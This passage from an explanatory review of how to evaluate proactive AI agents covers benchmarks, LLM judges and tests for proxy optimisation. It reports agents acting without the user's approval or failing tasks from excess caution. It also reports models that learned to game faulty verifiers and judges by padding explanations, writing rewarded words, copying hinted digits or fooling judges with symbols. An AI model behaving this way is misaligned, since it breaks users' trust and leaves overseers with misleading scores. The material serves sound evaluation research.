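Annotators also accepted more reminders when the agent had found some content in the database or files (59.0%) than when it had not (40.8%). The gap shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared reminders at the same moments and allowed for differences between models. The agents chose when to search, so even this smaller gap may not be entirely due to what they found.

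### Automated judges that disagree with people

Pei and colleagues also tested whether small language models could predict the annotators' verdicts. Qwen3.5-9B matched 48.5% of 400 verdicts before training and 56.0% after training on 7,600 others. Annotators accepted about 55% of all responses, so a program that approved everything would probably have done about as well as the trained model. ProactiveBench's reward model matched human judgments far more often, but those judgments were majority votes, which are easier to predict than one person's verdict.

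Training also made the small judge worse at explaining a verdict. Before training, it correctly identified the verdict, the timing and the extent of the action together in 33.8% of cases, but afterwards it did so in only 22.8%. A team that looked only at the improved verdicts would miss this and give its agent worse advice about what to change. Pei and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory, and larger judges might do much better.

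Every scenario in the benchmark had passed automatic checks and a review by a language model before people audited it. The human reviewers still sent 111 of the 400 scenarios back for revision. In most of those cases, the first two reviewers disagreed about whether to approve the scenario, and a third sided against approval.

The first two reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether to approve 165 of the 400 scenarios. People might disagree about the agents' responses as well, but only one annotator judged each response, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed or how high a judge's match rate could go. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline response may be useful to one person and intrusive to another, and that their annotators had similar backgrounds.

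HALO's verdicts are therefore closest to the second signal, with an outsider judging on the user's behalf. The annotators could see problems that a flattered user might overlook, but they could not observe whether anyone's life improved.

### Trust and task capability in Proactivity-Gym

HALO resets its world after every response, so annoying a user has no effect on an agent's later interactions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym to track these later effects. It contains ten scenarios, each with three versions of the user and lasting seven to ten simulated days.

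In one scenario, a user asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should notice that the user's laptop needs a £10 cable to connect to the monitor, and offer the two together. One version of the user wants to approve even the saving of a shopping plan, another lets the agent save the plan, and a third lets it spend the £160. If the agent buys the monitor and the price later falls to £135, it should prepare a claim for the £15 difference, which it can't do if it never made the purchase.

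Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. Each combination went through every version of every scenario three times, for 2,070 runs in all. They measured four things:

- *Task capability* is how well the agent identified needs and did the work, from 0 to 100.
- *Temporal allocation* is how often the agent dealt with an urgent task first and explicitly postponed a competing one.
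- *Depth agreement* is how often the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something privately, suggesting it or carrying it out.
- *Judged trust* is the average of two LLM judges' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how understandable, competent and reliable the agent seemed, how attached the user would feel to it, and how much faith they would have in it.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest task capability, 65.1, but got the depth right in only 52.4% of tasks. The LLM judges still gave it 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for competence. Across all runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. Oh and colleagues conclude that LLM judges often conflate capability with trust, and overlook when agents take more or less initiative than the user wants.

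They also had 30 people who knew language models well read week-long logs in which the agent's work was always correct but it sometimes ignored the user's instructions about approval. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had followed those instructions broke them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to following them. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants thought the last action was appropriate. One wrote, "I do not think there was any major harm in the end", but still trusted the agent less.

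This is good evidence that people care about more than correct results, but the comparison with LLM judges is indirect because the people and the judges rated different logs. The definition of trust also includes competence and reliability, so a sensible judge's trust ratings should correlate somewhat with task capability. The agents in the human study always did correct work, so the trust ratings from that study cannot show how much a mistake would have mattered.

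The judges' tolerance may also be partly reasonable. When simulated users had told agents to go ahead, the agents failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of tasks, often because they were too cautious. People seem to mind excessive caution less than action without permission. When the user had required approval, participants chose an agent that asked first but left something out over one that did complete work without asking 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the job, they chose an agent that went ahead but did incomplete work over one that asked and did complete work only 15.0% of the time. A single rate of depth agreement counts excessive caution and acting without permission as equal mistakes.

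Acceptance can also depend heavily on timing. Participants said they would accept correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current work, but in 97.8% when the agent worked overnight, even though the overnight work needed correcting. On average, they were willing to spend about 20 minutes correcting it. Whether they would benefit from accepting depends on how long the job would have taken them. One participant said he would accept only if correcting the work was much quicker than starting from scratch.

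### What simulated users cannot establish

A simulated user's approval depends on its designers' assumptions. In Proactivity-Gym, a fixed program decides whether the user approves, declines or postpones a request, and a language model only phrases the reply. This is a fair way to test whether an agent respects a stated preference, but it can't show whether real people would approve requests without reading them, change their minds, or stop using the agent. Qwen3.8-27B both writes the users' replies and serves as one of the two judges, so any blind spots it has could affect both the replies and the judgments.

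During training, Sun and colleagues' agent almost never asked simulated users questions that took a lot of effort to answer, but it asked real programmers more such questions than either of the other agents did. The simulator counted a question as easy if a hidden, precise description of the bug contained the answer, but a real person may not have such a description in mind.

The choice of simulator also affects the scores. Sun and colleagues' trained agent scored 74.9 for needing little user effort when GPT-4o simulated the users and 89.5 when GPT-5 did, though they call the agent robust to the choice of simulator. An evaluator who tested two agents, each with a different simulator, could mistake such a difference for progress.

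Replacing simulated users with real people does not fully solve the problem. Sun and colleagues paid programmers $5 per task to work on benchmark problems, and Oh and colleagues asked participants to imagine being somebody else. These people could honestly say what they liked, but none of them needed the bug fixed or the monitor delivered, so the studies could not measure the fourth signal.

An evaluator can use a simulation to compare the same week with and without the agent, or to test situations too dangerous to try on people. The results apply only to the simulated world, but if an agent does harm even there, a developer has good reason not to release it.

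### Comparing an action with silence

Tang and colleagues treat each moment as a choice among staying silent, asking a question, offering help and acting. The agent first rules out anything it has no permission to do and anything with too great a chance of severe harm. It then compares the best remaining action with silence:

Δ = max *Q*(*a*) − *Q*(silent)

*Q* is the expected value of a choice, counting both its immediate effects and what the agent can do later. The agent should act only if Δ is positive.

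Silence can have a high value because the agent may still speak later. Suppose a proposal would save the user 10 minutes now. If the agent waits for tomorrow's test results, it can make a better proposal that would save 14 minutes if the user still needs it, which is 90% likely. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 minutes, so Δ is 10 − 12.6 = −2.6 and the agent should wait, even though the user would have welcomed the proposal today.

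The framework also keeps approval separate from permission. Only verified consent can change the record of what the agent may do. Accepting ten drafted emails therefore does not authorise the agent to send the eleventh.

Users' responses are a poor guide to Δ because the agent gets none when it stays silent. An agent that learns only from whether users accept its proposals will favour times when people readily say yes and overlook people who would have benefited more.

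For similar reasons, Tang and colleagues argue that offline classification, which tests on recorded examples whether an agent can tell when help is needed, does not by itself predict the benefit of deploying the agent. They cite work on an "intervention paradox", in which a program predicts failures well but makes results worse by intervening. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks would fail without help, and a detector flags 18 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. If intervening rescues 6 of the failing tasks and ruins 8 that would have succeeded, successes fall from 80 to 78, even though most evaluations would rate the detector as good.

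A good offline score doesn't guarantee a benefit to the user, but such scores may still be useful, because an agent that can't recognise a need is unlikely to help with it. None of the thirteen studies that Tang and colleagues tabulate can show how closely offline scores and benefit are related.

### Withholding half of the proposals

A randomised test measures incremental value directly. Suppose an agent finds 200 jobs that it would normally propose to a team. A program shows the team 100 of these proposals, chosen at random, and withholds the rest. After two weeks, somebody checks whether each job is done, no matter who did it.

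| | Shown | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted | 90 | – |
| Jobs done after two weeks | 70 | 62 |

An evaluator who measured acceptance would report 90%, and one who counted finished jobs would credit the agent with 70. But people did 62 of the 100 jobs that the agent never mentioned, so the estimated gain is 8 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on how many proposals users accepted.

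The comparison has to include the proposals that users saw and rejected. Suppose 69 of the 90 accepted jobs were done, or 77%. Comparing that with the 62% for the withheld group would suggest a gain of 15 points, nearly twice the correct estimate. This is because users probably accepted proposals for jobs they already meant to do, while the withheld group also includes jobs they didn't mean to do.

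The gain is also uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 21 points, so the agent may have made no difference or helped a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38)/0.08² ≈ 550

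proposals in each group. At 30 proposals a week, that would take about 37 weeks.

Even if the 8-point gain were certain, it might not be worth the user's time. If each proposal takes the user 3 minutes, showing 100 takes 300 minutes and gets eight more jobs done, so each extra job has to be worth at least 38 minutes. But counting finished jobs leaves out the time an agent saves on jobs people would have done anyway. If its drafts saved 10 minutes on each of 62 such jobs, that alone would be worth 620 minutes. The team should measure time spent as well as completion.

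The program must also choose at random which proposals to withhold, after the agent has decided what to propose. If the agent chooses instead, it may withhold its weakest ones. People can also spoil the comparison, for example if a developer who sees one proposal tells a colleague about a related job in the withheld group. Putting related jobs in the same group can reduce this problem.

A company that already shows most of its agent's proposals can use its logs to estimate what would happen if it showed none, provided that chance played some part in which proposals people saw. Suppose the agent showed each eligible proposal with a probability of 80%. An evaluator would give each withheld case a weight of five, because it represents itself and four cases in which the proposal was shown. This works only if the log records the probabilities. If the agent always showed a certain kind of proposal,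 reweighting cannot estimate what would have happened without it.

### Urgent help and slow benefits

Withholding an agent's suggestion in a randomised trial does no harm if it is about tidying a folder, but could if it warns that a patient's prescription is about to run out. Tang and colleagues would allow randomised trials only with ethics approval, safety guardrails and *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty about whether the intervention helps. An evaluator who is confident that a warning will prevent serious harm lacks that uncertainty, so the agent should give the warning.

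Before the test begins, the people running it should list the kinds of proposal the agent must never withhold. They should also tell users that the agent sometimes withholds proposals, and should let them opt out. If a job whose proposal was withheld becomes urgent during the test, the agent should raise it at once. The evaluator should still count that job in the withheld group, because moving it would leave only the easier jobs there.

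Because of these exclusions, the test will not show how much urgent warnings help. To study those warnings, a team can randomise something less dangerous than whether the user is warned, such as which of two wordings the user sees, provided that both are likely to work. It can also review past emergencies to see whether a warning would have arrived in time to change anything. Both methods give weaker evidence than withholding warnings at random, but withholding them would let preventable harm happen.

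A team can withhold a smaller share of ordinary proposals. If it withholds only 20%, it needs about 1,770 proposals instead of 1,100 to detect the 8-point gain, so the test takes 60% longer. But it withholds about 350 proposals instead of 550, so fewer people miss out on help. The team can also delay proposals by a week instead of withholding them for good, which tests whether hearing about a job early helps.

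The measured benefit of a proposal can change over months. Suppose that after three months the completion rates are 71% for shown jobs and 69% for withheld ones. The 8-point gain has shrunk to 2 points, so the agent mostly sped up jobs that would have been done anyway. Other benefits take longer to appear. A backup test may seem worthless for a year and then prevent a loss that would have ruined the company.

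Slow effects also carry over from one proposal to the next. A developer may gradually come to trust the agent too much, or forget how to do a job that it always does for her. Randomising individual proposals can't detect this, because the same developer is in both groups. The team would have to randomise people instead, so that some used the agent for several months while others waited to start. If 20 people in such a test receive 55 proposals each, and the results for one person are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the 1,100 proposals provide only about as much information as 300 independent ones.

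## Testing an evaluation for proxy optimisation

A randomised comparison of making proposals with making none can take most of a year, and meanwhile a score still determines which proposals people see. By testing the evaluation itself, a team can find out sooner whether the score no longer reflects the proposals' value. The five procedures below take from an afternoon to three months.

### Planted proposals

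In the quickest test, which needs no agent, the team writes proposals whose worth it already knows, mixes them with ordinary ones, and sees how the evaluation scores them. Past work is a good source of these proposals. For example, an engineer could take a repair that ended up saving weeks, describe it as it looked before anyone could prove it would help, and pair it with a perfectly documented correction to a comment in the same code.

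Writing up each job twice, with thin and with full documentation, shows what the score responds to. Suppose the average scores for 20 such pairs are:

| | Thin documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial job | 35 | 80 |
| Valuable job | 45 | 90 |

Documentation adds 45 points and value adds only 10, so a documented trivial job scores 35 points higher than a valuable one that is hard to prove. That order is the warning sign, and the other two cells show that it arises because the score responds to value, but far too weakly. The thinly documented version must still contain everything its author could reasonably have known, or it will deserve its low score.

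Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested scoring methods in a similar way before using them to train a model. The model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program can work out which facts determined each decision, so every explanation has a known true score. The researchers generated explanations, including some padded with irrelevant facts, and measured each method's *selection error*, the share of pairs in which it preferred the worse explanation (a tie counts as half). A method that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance. One that checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision still had an error of 20.8%, because it could not detect padding: adding irrelevant facts to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

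A team can calculate selection error for its planted pairs too. But the pairs can only reveal faults that somebody thought to plant, and an agent may find others.

### Selection pressure

To see what happens when an agent searches for high scores, the team can have it draft 64 candidates for each of 50 situations. From each batch, the team takes the first candidate and the highest-scoring of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People who see neither the scores nor the batch sizes then rate the winners from 1 to 5. The same candidate often wins more than once, so they have about 163 proposals to rate instead of 200. The results might look like this:

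| Candidates | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 74 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 82 | 2.6 |

The score keeps rising while the rating stalls and then falls, a pattern consistent with overoptimisation theory. If the change in rating between two batch sizes has a standard deviation of about one point across situations, each average change has a standard error of about 0.14. The rise from 3.0 to 3.1 could therefore be chance, but the fall to 2.6 probably isn't. The team should choose among no more than 16 candidates for now, and read the winners from the batches of 64 to find out what the score overrates.

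Checking how well the score correlates with ratings across all proposals would be cheaper but can mislead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question, because much of the overall agreement was about which questions tended to get good answers. Landesberg also measured how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

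recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (best possible quality − quality of random choices)

The result was 21%. A judge of proposals could have the same weakness if it could identify which projects had serious problems but not which proposal would solve them.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of comparisons were ties. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, recovery rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, and direct comparison helped less consistently when there were four answers to choose from. Choosing among more options is harder in general. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified run from among several flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed run. Some of that drop is inevitable because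 each extra candidate is another chance to make a mistake.

Stronger selection can also keep improving results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), LLM judges chose among a model's answers, and the gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. However, the independent grader was another language model, which may have favoured the same kinds of answers as the judges.

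In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems, then checked the answers against a key that was not used in training. The share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason normally. But an evaluator who relied on those three judges would have missed most of the problem, so a selection test should use human raters.

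Even a well-run test can miss faults that are rare or that an agent would learn only in training. A kind of overrated proposal that appears once in 1,000 drafts would appear about three times in this test, too rarely to noticeably change an average.

### The mix of work

An agent can drift towards small jobs without any change in its average score. Suppose it makes 100 proposals a month:

| Size of job | January: proposals | January: average score | June: proposals | June: average score |
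|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 40 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| An hour to a day | 40 | 70 | 25 | 68 |
| More than a day | 20 | 60 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 100 | 72 |

Every kind of proposal scored worse in June, but the average stayed at 72 because the agent made more of the kind that scores well.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, cites a similar case. Three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy held steady or rose.

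To track the mix of proposals, a team needs to record each proposal's size and type, and the age of the problem it addresses. Somebody other than the agent should estimate the size, and the team can date a problem from the first ticket or error message about it. If the typical age falls from two months to two days, the agent may be ignoring old problems or creating new ones to fix. The team should count several proposals about the same problem as one, because otherwise an agent that splits a large repair into smaller proposals will appear to have stopped proposing large repairs.

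The mix of proposals can change for good reasons. The agent may have finished the large jobs, or the team may have just released something that needs many small corrections. The team should compare the agent's proposals with its own backlog and with what users ask for. If large jobs still make up 20% of the backlog but have fallen from 20% to 5% of proposals, the team should investigate the evaluation.

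### Shadow-mode logs

A team can't tell from the proposals an agent shows which ones its score filtered out. To find out, the team can run the agent in shadow mode, where it makes decisions without showing them. For each decision, the team should log the time, the evidence available, every candidate with its score, and the action the agent chose. The log should include copies of the evidence, because tickets and web pages change.

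Annotators then label a sample of decisions using only what was known at the time. Suppose a library's release notes mention a change on the 1st, and the change breaks the team's software on the 20th. An annotator who knows about the failure will probably call the agent's silence on the 1st a mistake, even if the notes gave no reason to expect trouble. Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend sampling quiet periods as well as moments when the agent had something to propose.

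If annotators rate the withheld candidates as highly as those the score would have shown, the score isn't helping the agent choose. The team should also count the candidates. An agent that showed 10 proposals out of 200 candidates was selective, whereas one that showed 10 out of 12 had few ideas or a low standard for showing them.

The team can also use the log to test a repair to the evaluation before it affects any user, by rescoring old candidates with the new rule and having annotators judge the ones whose outcome changes. But the log can't show how users would have responded. It may also contain private messages and records of when people were working, so Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest keeping redacted excerpts and hiding an individual's interruption habits from the rest of the team.

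### Going back after 30 and 90 days

The slowest of the five procedures starts with a random sample of accepted proposals, half with high scores and half with low ones. After 30 days, and again after 90, a reviewer checks whether people still use each result, have undone it or have forgotten it. Software can find most reversals, but to find forgotten work the reviewer has to look at usage records or ask the person who approved it what it was for.

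Reviewers should check the same items twice because usefulness can change over time. People may read a new weekly report for a month and then stop. The first half of a larger change may look useless at 30 days but be essential at 90. The sample should also include some rejected proposals, because if the team later did the same work by hand, the rejection was probably wrong.

Suppose that after 90 days people still use 14 of 30 high-scoring results and 15 of 30 low-scoring ones. This suggests that the score barely predicts which results last, but with samples this small, the true difference could be 20 percentage points in either direction. The team would have to combine several months of results, and by then it may have replaced the agent. A result can also last without helping, since people seldom bother to delete useless code. The team can only learn what would have happened without the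 proposals by withholding some of them at random.

### What training on faulty checks does

Several experiments published in 2026 deliberately introduced errors into the *verifier*, the check that rewards a model during training, while keeping an exact check for comparison. Researchers distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the model writes, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer.

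A short calculation shows why models tolerate random errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊, so the advantage of being right is

*J* = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

If both error rates are 20%, *J* is 0.6, and the model still learns in the right direction but from a weaker signal. If both are 50%, *J* is zero and the model learns nothing.

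Systematic errors differ from random ones because the model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the model switched to another format. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when "Certainly" was rewarded, and 0.6% when "python" was. A model can still do the sum correctly after writing "Certainly", but when "python" was rewarded, it learned to write code and make up the output. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the damage, because the model had not yet learned to use the word.

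In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

They also prove that a record of the training, however complete, cannot in general reveal such a problem. If the verifier accepts the same answers in a world where all of them are right and in one where half are wrong, training will produce the same answers, rewards and updates in both, and any monitor that reads only this record will raise the alarm equally often. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, so somebody has to supply separate information about what is correct.

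Moya and colleagues did this by auditing accepted answers. Each update pushed the model away from the errors the audit found, but left out any part of the push that would change how fast acceptance was rising. If the model makes fewer errors while acceptance rises at the same rate, it must be giving more correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The method's proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that the audits are accurate and that they cover every error the model makes. However, the result from auditing a quarter of the answers suggests that partial coverage can be enough.

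In the access-control experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several faulty verifiers. Its true score before training was 0.731. These results come from single runs:

| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end | True score on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Checks that cited facts are sufficient | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Checks that no important fact is missing | 1.000 | 0.692 |
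| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time, at random | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |

Training with the second and third verifiers led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. The fourth gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading did about as much damage as padding, so the claim that random errors are mild needs qualifying. However, anyone watching would have seen the low score from random misreading, whereas the padded explanations looked perfect. The verifier with a missing rule gave the wrong level of reward but usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm.

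When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten runs, but the drop was clear in only seven. The score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain why the drop was smaller, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Adding the missing measurement worked well as a remedy. The exact verifier penalises irrelevant facts as well as missing ones, which removes the reward for padding. Using a trusted verifier some of the time helped less. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic task, consulting one at every tenth step let the model recover from a plateau, but preventing collapse required consulting it at every second step. The model kept producing the rewarded word anyway. Corrections designed for random errors failed when the wrong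 labels came from the model's own typical mistakes.

### How far this applies to proposals

Choosing proposals resembles these settings in that the agent can learn to produce what the check overrates. An agent can easily write full documentation for a trivial job, so a check that overrates such documentation is more dangerous than a judge who gives one proposal in five a random score. The damage might look more like the plateau with "Certainly" than the collapse with "python", because the agent would still do its small jobs correctly.

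These experiments differ greatly from judging an agent's proposals, though. The models were small and answered questions chosen by somebody else, and a program could check their answers against the right ones. A proposal's value is a matter of degree, and nobody knows it for certain even months later. The digit experiment also made cheating unusually easy, since the answer to copy was in the prompt and the model had already been trained on such errors. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained models on checks of agents' work over many steps, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used models from the Qwen family. The experiments are good evidence that a team should look for errors its agent can exploit, but they can't be used to predict how quickly an agent will find them.

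### One evaluation record

A team can record its test results in one place, with a line for each of the five qualities. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a team should set its own before it sees any results.

| Quality | Evidence | Who or what judges it | Redesign the evaluation if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Planted pairs, selection test, mix of work | Two engineers who don't see the scores | Trivia wins more than 4 of 20 pairs, or ratings fall as scores rise |
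| Grounding | Claims checked against their sources | A program for links, a person for a sample of claims | Unsupported proposals score as well as supported ones |
| Gates | Permission log, random sample of rejections | A program for permission, a person for rejections | Any unauthorised action passes, or over 10% of rejections were wrong |
| Low noise | Shadow-mode log, including quiet moments | Annotators who see only the evidence from that time | Withheld candidates rate as highly as shown ones |
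| Benefit to the user | Reviews after 30 and 90 days, randomised withholding | Users and usage records | High scorers last no longer than low scorers over six months |

The record should also give the dates and the versions of the agent and the evaluation, since a change to either can make old results irrelevant.

Most of these triggers are disagreements between the score and independent evidence. If an agent makes many unsupported claims and scores badly for them, the evaluation is working and the agent needs fixing, but if it scores well despite them, the evaluation is at fault. The team should not average the five lines, because a strong result on one could hide a failure on another.

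### When raters disagree

The record is only as reliable as the raters' judgments. Suppose two raters each call 70% of proposals worthwhile and agree 80% of the time. They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement rises from chance towards perfect agreement, which here is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, or only about halfway. If kappa is low, a flat line in the selection test may mean only that the raters couldn't tell the proposals apart. To find out, the team can mix in proposals of known value, much as METR did with human-written changes. If engineers disagree about which half of a planted pair matters more, the team should drop that pair from the test and settle its own priorities.

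Adding LLM judges is a poor substitute for adding a second person. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdicts were equivalent to about two independent votes.

It may help to have raters list what the project most needs before they read an agent's proposal. When Zhou made the judging model write down its own answer first, the model accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. However, a mathematics problem has one right answer, while a good proposal may be something the rater never thought of, so a proposal that doesn't match the list should get a closer look rather than an automatic rejection.

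### What audits cost

Auditing a quarter of accepted work takes little effort when a program can look up the correct answers. If people need 10 minutes to review each proposal and a company accepts 1,000 a week, the audit takes about 42 hours a week. The company could instead review every large proposal and a small random share of the chores, and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. But if it reviews only 2% of chores, each mistake it finds among them counts as 50 in its estimate of total mistakes, so the estimate will vary a lot from week to week. Even if 60 reviews find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

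The five procedures don't need to be run equally often. Rescoring planted pairs takes almost no effort, so a team can do it after every change to the evaluation. The selection test takes one rater about 27 hours at 10 minutes per proposal, so it makes more sense to run it before a major release or before the score becomes a training reward.

### Audits that become targets

If a team trains its agent on an audit, the agent can learn to exploit the audit too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted empty or meaningless answers containing certain symbols. Researchers retrained it on the symbols they had found, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers in a training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other symbols that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained against judges that reason before answering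 learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality.

An audit can become a target even when no model is trained on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions, each of which would rank 70% of planted pairs correctly in the long run. On a set of 20 pairs, a typical version gets 14 right, but the best of the 20 will probably get 17 or 18 by luck. The developer will keep that version and believe the judge has improved.

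The team therefore needs two sets of audits. It can use the first to correct the agent and the judge as often as it likes. Different people should write and hold the second, and use it only to decide whether the evaluation still works. Once a result from the second set has led to a change in the agent or the judge, those examples belong in the first set, and somebody has to write new ones.
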